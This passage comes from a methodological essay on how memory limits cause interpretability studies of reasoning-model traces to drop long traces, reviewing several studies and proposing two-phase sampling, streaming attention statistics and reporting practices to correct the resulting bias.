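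Kurtosis, the statistic used to identify the heads, also depends on trace length. If a head concentrated all its attention on one sentence in a trace of $n$ sentences, its kurtosis would be about $n-2$, or 142 for a trace of 144 sentences and 498 for one of 500. Long traces can therefore contribute much larger values to a head's average score, and a few of them could determine which heads rank highest.

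To find receiver heads in a smaller model from the same family, Rosser and colleagues looked for the heads with the highest kurtosis in traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. They found different heads at different lengths. They also compared how much attention different types of text received at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The opening restatement of the problem and the final answer always received the most, probably because heads tend to attend most to the first tokens and nearby ones. Among the other types, calculations stood out in shorter traces, while planning, doubt and self-checking stood out in longer ones.

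If this pattern is real, leaving out long traces would make planning and self-checking look less important than they are. The claim about sentence types would then hold more strongly in long traces and might not hold in very short ones.

But the evidence is only suggestive. The figures appear to show a single trace at each length, so the differences could come from the problems rather than the lengths. A different head could also rank first by chance, since a correlation of 0.67 is low enough for the ranking to change between samples of similar length. The researchers also divided the text into blocks of 32 tokens. This is close to the 29-token average for sentences in the original study, but many blocks would have contained parts of two sentences with different functions.

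The change of model also makes it harder to compare the two studies. When Bogdan and colleagues repeated their analysis on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same types of sentence received the most attention, but receiver heads were no longer more common in later layers. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the original model as in its base model, but this difference did not appear with the Llama model. Some results about receiver heads therefore depend on the model, even without a change in trace length.

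A better test would use one model and many questions, each with both short and long attempts. Researchers could rank the heads separately on the short and long attempts and see how well the rankings agree. Some disagreement is due to chance, so they would also need to compare rankings from two groups of short attempts. If the short and long rankings agree about as well as the two short ones, the ranking doesn't depend on length. To test the claim about sentence types, they could compare sentences that have similar amounts of text before and after them.

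### Plausible change: how answers depend on the trace

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models count records scattered through a long passage. With thinking mode on, a model typically lists the records one by one in its trace, then gives the total. The researchers examined the internals of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on prompts of about 10,000 tokens.

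In Qwen and Gemma, some attention heads attend to the next record in the passage just before the model lists it. Ablating these heads raised the rate at which the model failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 points in Gemma. Ablating random heads in the same layers raised it by only 7 to 10 points.

They also tested where the final answer comes from. When they zeroed the activations at the original records after the trace was complete, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they instead zeroed the activations at the trace, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. The answer therefore depends on the model's list in the trace and no longer on the original records.

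The study tested accuracy at several passage lengths. The table shows how often four of the models gave the right total for passages with five records.

| Model | 1,000 tokens, thinking off | 1,000 tokens, thinking on | 20,000 tokens, thinking off | 20,000 tokens, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37% | 100% | 33% | 43% |
| Nemotron v2 9B | 40% | 100% | 3% | 33% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 47% | 97% | 13% | 73% |
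| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 97% | 17% | 70% |

With thinking on, all four models were less accurate on long passages than on short ones. But the benefit of thinking was smaller on long passages for the first two models and larger for the other two, so a study limited to short passages could overestimate or underestimate it.

Shan and colleagues suggest that small errors build up as the model lists more records. If each of $N$ steps fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the total is right with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. Gemma-4-E4B's 43% accuracy on five records at 20,000 tokens implies a failure rate of about 15% per record. At that rate, the model would count 20 records correctly less than 4% of the time.

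The experiments on the models' internals don't show what happens at 20,000 tokens. The model may still rely on the same heads, with those heads failing more often, or it may switch to another method. Repeating the ablation at that length would help distinguish these possibilities. The study also varied the length of the passage, not the trace, so a longer trace might affect the heads differently.

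The choice of traces may make the process look tidier than it usually is. The researchers analyzed only list items that their software could identify and excluded passages where the model reflected on its own work. In one comparison, a simple classifier predicted the model's running count of records from its activations with 98% accuracy in thinking mode and 46% without it. But the thinking-mode figure comes from complete traces with consecutive numbering, so the activations may partly reflect the written numbers.

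A separate experiment avoided that problem by using lists without numbers. The researchers copied activations from a later item to an earlier one, and the model usually skipped ahead to match (24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma). When they copied each item's own activations back into it, the model skipped ahead in none of the 30 trials for Qwen and 2 of 30 for Gemma. This is good evidence that the models keep an internal count, at least in the traces analyzed.

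In a long trace, a model might count the same records twice and get different totals. Researchers could find such traces and set the activations for one count at a time to zero. This would show whether the answer depends on the first count, the second or both.

### Plausible change: backtracking and commitment

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues found that a confidence direction affects whether a model backtracks after proposing an answer. They included much longer traces than most studies, so the main uncertainty is whether the effect changes over the course of a trace. The average change in probability combines early and late proposals, but a model that has already reconsidered its answer 20 times might respond differently from one that has just proposed its first answer.

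The researchers could check whether the effect of steering depends on the number of earlier proposals by plotting one against the other for the traces they kept. If the effect stayed the same, the unfinished traces, which may contain many proposals, would be less likely to change the result. If the effect weakened with each proposal, the published average would probably be too high for long traces.

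Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary is more likely to depend on length. If a long trace contains several confident wrong guesses, confidence may jump several times, and where the boundary falls depends on which jump the researchers count. The most direct test for the two models with a memory filter is to run the same analysis on the traces that didn't fit in memory. The method uses only the model's answers and its confidence at each cut, so it shouldn't require storing full attention patterns.

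### Plausible change: features that respond to wording

Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by running a sparse autoencoder on reasoning text and ordinary text, then selecting the features whose activity differs most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or just to the words that often accompany it. The study selected the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

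Each feature was tested by inserting a few of the words that activated it most into ordinary web text. This made 45 to 90% of the features more active, though some only slightly. In the main experiments, which included one distilled reasoning model, the effect was large for 23 to 66% of features.

They then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. For each feature, a language model tried to write ordinary text that activated it and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it no longer did. None met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed. The researchers note that reasoning could still be spread across many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

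Every input was at most 64 tokens long, so these experiments could not have detected a feature that tracks a return to an assumption made 2,000 tokens earlier. The negative result therefore applies only to what features do in short texts, and longer inputs might reveal features that do more.

Features that respond to wording can also create a misleading trend with trace length. If long traces contain more words such as "wait", a feature that responds to "wait" will be active more often in them, even if the model reasons the same way. Researchers could test whether wording explains the trend by rewording the sentences that express doubt, without changing their meaning, and checking whether the trend disappears.

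The effects of suppressing features can also depend on length. Cheng and colleagues suppressed one feature in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and found that outputs became about five and a half times as long, while lexical diversity fell by 63%. They interpret this as the model writing repetitive text after losing an important part of its reasoning. But they measured diversity by dividing the number of different words by the total number of tokens, and this ratio normally falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. These figures imply that the outputs contained about twice as many different words as before. Comparing excerpts of equal length would show how much of the fall is due to repetition.

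Suppressing this feature also eliminated final answers in the required format. If some of the longer outputs hit a generation cap, that could explain part of this result, so researchers need to report how many outputs hit it in each condition.

### No sign of change: findings that held up on harder problems

Cheng and colleagues found that the strength of the model's dominant feature barely changed between easy, medium and hard problems. But the feature accounted for 82% of the 100 tokens with the strongest activations on easy problems, 96% on medium ones and 100% on hard ones. Among the tokens that activated the top 20 features, the share of numbers fell from 17% on easy problems to 8% on hard ones, while the share of ordinary words rose from 28% to 38%.

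The feature's strength is therefore more stable than the wider pattern of activity. The researchers describe the feature as a monitor of the reasoning process, partly because it is active on phrases such as "Wait, let's see". The tests by Ma and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a feature that responds to such phrases could be equally strong on every kind of problem without monitoring anything.

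The comparison also varied difficulty rather than length. To test the effect of length directly, the researchers could measure the feature in successive parts of the same long traces. They would also need an autoencoder trained on complete traces instead of 1,024-token sequences.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on problems of increasing size. They built an attribution graph for each step of a solution, measured properties such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict whether the step was wrong. On arithmetic problems, the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 92% of the time. The best competing method reached 76%, and guessing would give 50%.

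The advantage was similar for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators. The researchers left out expressions with 3 operators because the model made too few mistakes on them. The similar results across lengths are useful evidence that the signs of an error don't disappear as problems get harder, but even a 10-operator expression has a short solution compared with a typical reasoning trace.

The classifier did much worse on types of problem that were not in its training data. The table shows how often the classifier ranked a wrong step above a correct one.

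| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on true-or-false logic | Tested on school word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 62% | 57% |
| True-or-false logic | 70% | 76% | 44% |
| School word problems | 55% | 46% | 70% |
| All three | 91% | 65% | 71% |

Errors evidently look different inside the model on different tasks. They may also look different at the start of a solution than after 10,000 tokens of failed attempts, in which case a classifier trained on short solutions would work poorly on long traces. Training on steps from both short and long traces might fix this, since the last row shows that a single classifier could learn all three tasks when its training data covered them.

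The classifier may partly be detecting a step's position, because attribution graphs grow with the amount of preceding text. The researchers discarded every step after the first mistake because human annotators often disagreed about whether those later steps were correct, so in a solution with a mistake, the wrong step is always the last one kept. If wrong steps tend to come later than correct ones overall, the classifier could score well partly by recognizing late steps.

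Discarding those steps also removed everything the model did after making a mistake. Reasoning models often make an error, notice it and recover, especially in long traces, but the study has no data on what the graphs look like during a recovery.

Researchers could measure how much position matters by comparing correct and wrong steps at the same position. They could then apply the trained classifier to steps that come 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens into a reasoning model's trace. This is difficult at present because attribution graphs take a lot of compute, but a small random sample of steps from each position would be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy.

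### Comparing a finding with and without the missing traces

The direct way to find out whether missing traces affected a result is to calculate it with and without them. Of the findings discussed here, only Bogdan and colleagues' ablation result comes close to having been checked this way. It stayed much the same whether they counted unfinished responses as wrong or left them out.

But both versions lack the endings of those responses. The comparison also doesn't test how the researchers identified receiver heads, because that depended on attention patterns in the original 20 traces. None of the studies discussed here reports measuring the model's internals in the traces it dropped and recalculating its main result.

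Researchers can run a partial version of this test on the traces they already have. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, could remove the five longest of their 20 traces, rank the heads again and check whether the same heads are at the top. They would need to repeat this with five traces removed at random, since any smaller sample would change the ranking somewhat. If removing the longest traces changed the ranking much more than removing random ones, adding even longer traces would probably change it again.

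## Ways to include long traces

A lab that can't analyze all its long traces can often analyze a few of them on a larger machine. If it picks them at random, they can represent the rest. The lab can also use methods that need less memory per trace. Some give exact results, while others ignore most of the links between tokens, which makes each measurement less accurate.

### Analyzing a random subset of long traces

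Survey statisticians call the first approach two-phase sampling, and they developed it to deal with people who don't return questionnaires. Mail surveys are cheap but often get few replies, while interviews get nearly complete answers at a much higher cost. *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 2004), a reprinted excerpt from their 1946 article, combines the two by mailing questionnaires and then interviewing a random sample of the people who don't reply. Interpretability researchers can similarly analyze the traces that an ordinary graphics card can handle, then use a larger machine to analyze a random sample of the rest.

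In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson published a general technique for samples in which some cases are more likely to be selected than others. It weights each selected case by one divided by its probability of selection. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls this weight the design weight. Here the researcher sets these probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them. Every long trace also has some chance of selection, a condition that a fixed memory limit violates.

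Suppose a model writes 800 short traces and 200 long ones. The researcher measures all the short traces and a random 20 of the long ones.

| Traces | Written | Measured | Average measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 800 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Long | 200 | 20 | 0.60 | 10 |

The estimated average is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.20 + 20 \times 10 \times 0.60}{1{,}000} = 0.28.$$

Leaving out the long traces would give 0.20, and pooling the 820 measured traces without weights would give 0.21.

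The researcher measured every short trace, so the sampling error in the estimated average over these 1,000 traces comes only from the sample of 20 long ones. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 among long traces, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.064. Long traces are a fifth of the total, so the standard error of the overall average is a fifth of that, or 0.013. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.31. Measuring 80 long traces instead of 20 would cut the overall standard error to 0.005.

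Long traces count for more in an average over tokens. If each of the 200 long traces is six times as long as a short one, together they contain 60% of all tokens, and the standard error rises to about 0.038.

Measuring every short trace may not be the best use of compute. Hansen and Hurwitz looked for the mix of questionnaires and interviews that gives the required precision at the lowest cost. The usual rule makes each case's chance of selection proportional to the standard deviation in its group divided by the square root of the cost of measuring it. Suppose a long trace takes 36 times as much compute to analyze as a short one, and the standard deviation among short traces is 0.2. Measuring about 470 short traces and 29 long ones would take the same compute as measuring 800 short traces and 20 long ones, and would lower the standard error from 0.013 to 0.011.

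*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a large survey of this kind in two American states. Only 27% of people replied by mail in one state and 39% in the other, for a total of about 53,000 replies. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 people who had not replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from over 90%. Each answer represented roughly 100 people who had not replied to the first survey. Statistics agencies still use the method. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) report in *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* that the Canadian Social Survey limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two of its rounds.

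The long traces have to be selected at random. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* points out that random selection lets analysts use standard measures of quality such as sampling error. A researcher who picked the 20 shortest of the long traces, or 20 that looked interesting, could not justify giving each one a weight of 10.

Some of the selected traces may be too long even for the larger machine. If 3 of the 20 failed, the share of all traces not represented in the sample would fall from 20% to about 3%. For a yes-or-no measurement, the gap between the worst-case bounds would narrow from 20 percentage points to about 3, before allowing for sampling error.

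Researchers can use the same design for unfinished traces. They can pick a random tenth of the traces that reached the generation cap, let the model continue them under a much higher cap, and weight each by 10. Traces stuck in a loop would still not finish, but researchers could estimate how many there are.

### Exact summaries without full attention patterns

Researchers often store full attention patterns just to compute a few numbers from them. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) computes such numbers block by block, the way FlashAttention computes attention, and uses them to detect answers that a source text doesn't support.

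The method works because the program can build up many summaries as running totals. If $s_{ij}$ is the score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the attention weight is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\ell_i}, \qquad \ell_i = \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}.$$

To find the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to the question, the program keeps one running total of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the question's tokens and another over all tokens, then divides the first by the second. It can compute the largest weight and the entropy (a measure of how widely the attention is spread) in the same pass.

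The attention that a token receives takes more work to compute. For token $j$, it is $\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}/\ell_i$, where each later token $i$ has its own $\ell_i$. The program has the final value of $\ell_i$ only after going through all of token $i$'s scores, so it has to store every $\ell_i$, go through the blocks again and recompute the scores. A search for receiver heads needs this second pass because it involves finding sentences that receive a lot of attention.

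Volodichev and colleagues timed both kinds of summary on one attention layer with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, using texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The one-pass summaries, together with a few individual weights, added 3 to 20% to the layer's computing time. With the attention received included, the increase was 16 to 58%. The added time was greatest when the response made up half the text, the largest share they tested. A reasoning trace is often nearly all response, so summarizing it could add more.

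The memory savings are much larger. The stored statistics for Qwen3-8B take 22.5 KiB per response token, or about 0.4 GB for 16,384 tokens, while the model's full attention patterns would take about 620 GB. The summaries were also more accurate than those computed from stored patterns, typically by a factor of a thousand or more, because the standard method rounds attention weights to 16 bits before adding them, while the block method adds them at higher precision.

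However, the researcher has to choose the summaries in advance. In this implementation, a few measurements, such as some properties of the attention graph, still need the whole pattern.

Averaging by sentence also saves memory. At 29 tokens per sentence, a 16,384-token trace has about 565 sentences. Sentence-by-sentence tables for all 1,920 heads of the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied would take about 1.2 GB, compared with about 1 TB for the full attention patterns. But an average doesn't show which words in a sentence received the attention.

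Attribution methods can work in blocks too. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less likely a fixed response becomes when parts of the prompt are masked, then divides that difference among the masked tokens. It rebuilds the attention weights block by block and recomputes other activations one layer at a time. The extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the attention computation still grows with the square of the length. Long traces would therefore fit in memory but could still take too long to analyze.

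Another option is to move data off the graphics card. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so Hanna and colleagues store on disk the part that turns features back into activations and load it only when needed. This reduces memory use to about that of the model alone, but it doesn't shrink the matrix of effects between features.

### Sampling positions and splitting the text

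Researchers can also sample within a trace, for example by picking 500 of 16,384 token positions at random and computing how each attends to all earlier tokens. The table of attention weights for one head then has 500 rows instead of 16,384, about 3% of its full size, and every row is exact. To estimate the total attention that a sentence receives, they add up the attention it receives in the sampled rows and multiply by 16,384/500, or about 33.

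Several methods for speeding up language models use similar samples to decide which links to compute. *RRAttention* (2026) takes one position from each fixed-length stretch and shifts the choice from head to head, so that together the heads cover all positions. *SampleAttention* (2024) tests how much is lost by sampling a 61,000-token text. For each of three heads, it selects the strongest tenth of the stripes in the attention pattern, using either all positions or 5% of them. For one head, the selection based on 5% of positions scored 81.6% on a measure of retained attention, compared with 86.3% for the selection based on all positions. For the other two heads, the two scores were within one point of each other.

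*FlexPrefill* (2025) instead uses the last block of positions to represent the whole text. That may work for speeding up a model, but in a reasoning trace it would show only what the model attends to at the end. Random samples, by contrast, miss rare events. If a head attends to an early assumption from only one position, a 3% sample of positions will miss it 97% of the time.

Splitting a trace into overlapping windows keeps all the text but loses some links between distant passages. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to monitor reasoning traces, using windows of 33,024 tokens that overlap by 6,144. They measured peak memory for one training step on a card with about 140 GiB of memory.

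| Trace length (tokens) | Whole trace | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| 49,200 | 39.6 GiB | 29.5 GiB |
| 99,100 | 71.5 GiB | 41.0 GiB |
| 165,500 | 114.0 GiB | 57.9 GiB |
| 208,000 | Out of memory | 65.1 GiB |

Training needs more memory than running a model, so these figures don't apply directly to interpretability work. Windows also change what the model computes, because a token can't attend to anything outside its own window. Only links between tokens less than about 6,000 tokens apart are certain to fall within a single window. Windows are therefore poorly suited to studying how a model returns to something it wrote much earlier.

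### How Stream prunes attention

Stream, the method that Rosser and colleagues developed, looks for the strongest links without computing the rest. It divides a trace into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, it then searches for the $k$ earlier blocks that match it best:

1. Divide the whole text into $k$ equal stretches, ignoring any that come after the block.
2. Split each stretch in half.
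3. Score each half by comparing the block with the first block in that half, using the best match between any two of their tokens.
4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each remaining stretch is a single block.

A text of 8,192 tokens has 256 blocks. If $k$ is 4, each stretch starts with 64 blocks and shrinks to one after six halvings. Each halving produces eight candidates, so the search needs at most 48 comparisons per block instead of up to 256. Doubling the text adds only one halving, or eight comparisons per block. Total time grows with $T \log T$, only slightly faster than the text length $T$, and memory grows in proportion to $T$.

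Rosser and colleagues search for the smallest $k$ at which the model, run with only the selected links, still produces the same two tokens in a row. They leave the first three layers intact because attention there is spread more widely and pruning it does more damage.

In traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, this removed 97 to 99% of the links. Storing the remaining links took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than storing the full patterns. Measured memory use grew roughly linearly with trace length, while computing time fitted the $T \log T$ prediction less closely. The researchers say their program runs slower than they would like because they haven't optimized it for particular hardware.

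The search can miss important links. It scores each half by its first block alone, so the first round may drop a crucial sentence in the middle of a stretch. Two matching tokens are also a weak test for a long trace, because the next two tokens may be easy to predict without most of the reasoning. The method covers only attention, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims from it.

Rosser and colleagues also tested whether a pruned model could find a fact hidden in a long text. Above 8,000 tokens, it often failed when the fact was near the end. They attribute this to the fixed value of $k$, the number of earlier blocks each block keeps links to. If $k$ is 6, a block with 10 earlier blocks keeps links to 60% of them, while a block with 500 keeps links to 1.2%. The paper's formula for the level of pruning contradicts its description, so it is unclear how heavy the pruning was when the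 failures began. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting $k$ vary, which could allow later blocks to keep more links.

This weakness matters because it affects the late parts of long reasoning traces, which other studies often leave out. It probably doesn't explain why Rosser and colleagues found different receiver heads at different lengths, since they appear to have chosen those heads from averages of the full patterns.

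### Measurement error that grows with length

If researchers prune a trace, they get a number, but they can't tell from that number alone how large the error is. If they drop the trace instead, they can report that it is missing.

*MagicPIG* (2024) explains that keeping only the strongest links causes bias, because many weak links can add up to a large share of the attention. Sampling links at random, in proportion to their attention weights, gave smaller errors than keeping the strongest links, until the budget reached about 12,000 tokens. But that test drew the sample using the exact weights, which a method that avoids computing them would have to approximate.

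The error can also grow quickly as a method keeps fewer links. *FlashBlock* (2026) reports this for one pruning method in a diffusion language model, which fills in text in several places at once, but the evidence is limited to the first layer and one random input. *FlexPrefill* reports that the share of links a head needs varies with the text's type and length. An error measured on short traces may therefore not apply to long ones.

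In an invented example, ablating a head has the same true effect for traces of every length, but the pruned method captures less of it in longer ones.

| Trace length (tokens) | True effect | Share captured | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 32,000 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 |

A researcher who trusted the last column would conclude that the head matters less in long traces. In this case, leaving out the long traces would have given a better estimate.

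The simplest check is to run the exact and approximate methods on the same short traces and plot the error against length. That trend may not hold beyond the lengths tested, so researchers also need checks on long traces. They can compute exact attention for a few random positions in each long trace and measure how much of it falls on the links that the pruned method kept.

Researchers can also combine the approximate method with two-phase sampling. Suppose the approximate method gives an average of 0.52 over all 200 long traces. The researchers then measure a random 20 of them exactly and find that the exact values average 0.08 higher, so the corrected average is 0.60. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for the long traces is about 0.021, compared with 0.064 from the 20 exact measurements alone. The correction removes the bias even if the approximate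 method is poor, but a poor method makes the differences more variable and the result less precise.

### What a paper should report

A paper should state its length limit, where the limit applies and why the researchers chose it. *Trace as State* (2026), which gives models their own earlier reasoning traces as extra input, explains in one sentence that it keeps only the first 50,000 characters of long traces so that the prompt fits within the model's capacity.

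The paper should also give the number of traces dropped at each stage and their lengths, with unfinished traces listed separately. If researchers know whether the dropped traces reached correct answers, they should report that too. Studies that compare two conditions should report these figures for each one.

Reporting results by length band lets readers see whether a finding changes as traces get longer. The next table shows how the two-phase example might look in a paper, with 20 more traces that reached the generation cap.

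| Trace length (tokens) | Traces | Correct answers | Measured | Average measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 | 800 | 93% | 800 | 0.20 |
| 4,001 to 16,000 | 150 | 78% | 15 | 0.55 |
| Over 16,000, finished | 50 | 60% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Reached the cap | 20 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown |

An average from five traces is imprecise, so each band also needs a standard error. Even so, the table shows that the measurement rises with length, which a single average of 0.28 would hide.

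Finally, the paper should include at least one sensitivity analysis for the traces that remain missing. If the measurement in this example can range from 0 to 1, the average over all 1,020 traces could be from 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the 20 unfinished ones and before sampling error. If the researchers had measured only the short traces, the range would be 0.16 to 0.37. When the range is too wide to support the conclusion, they can add a tipping-point analysis, which finds how different the missing traces would have to be from the measured ones to change the conclusion.

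All of this requires a record of every trace, including those the researchers don't analyze. Each trace's question, length, answer and any reason for exclusion take up very little space, even when the activations would fill a disk.
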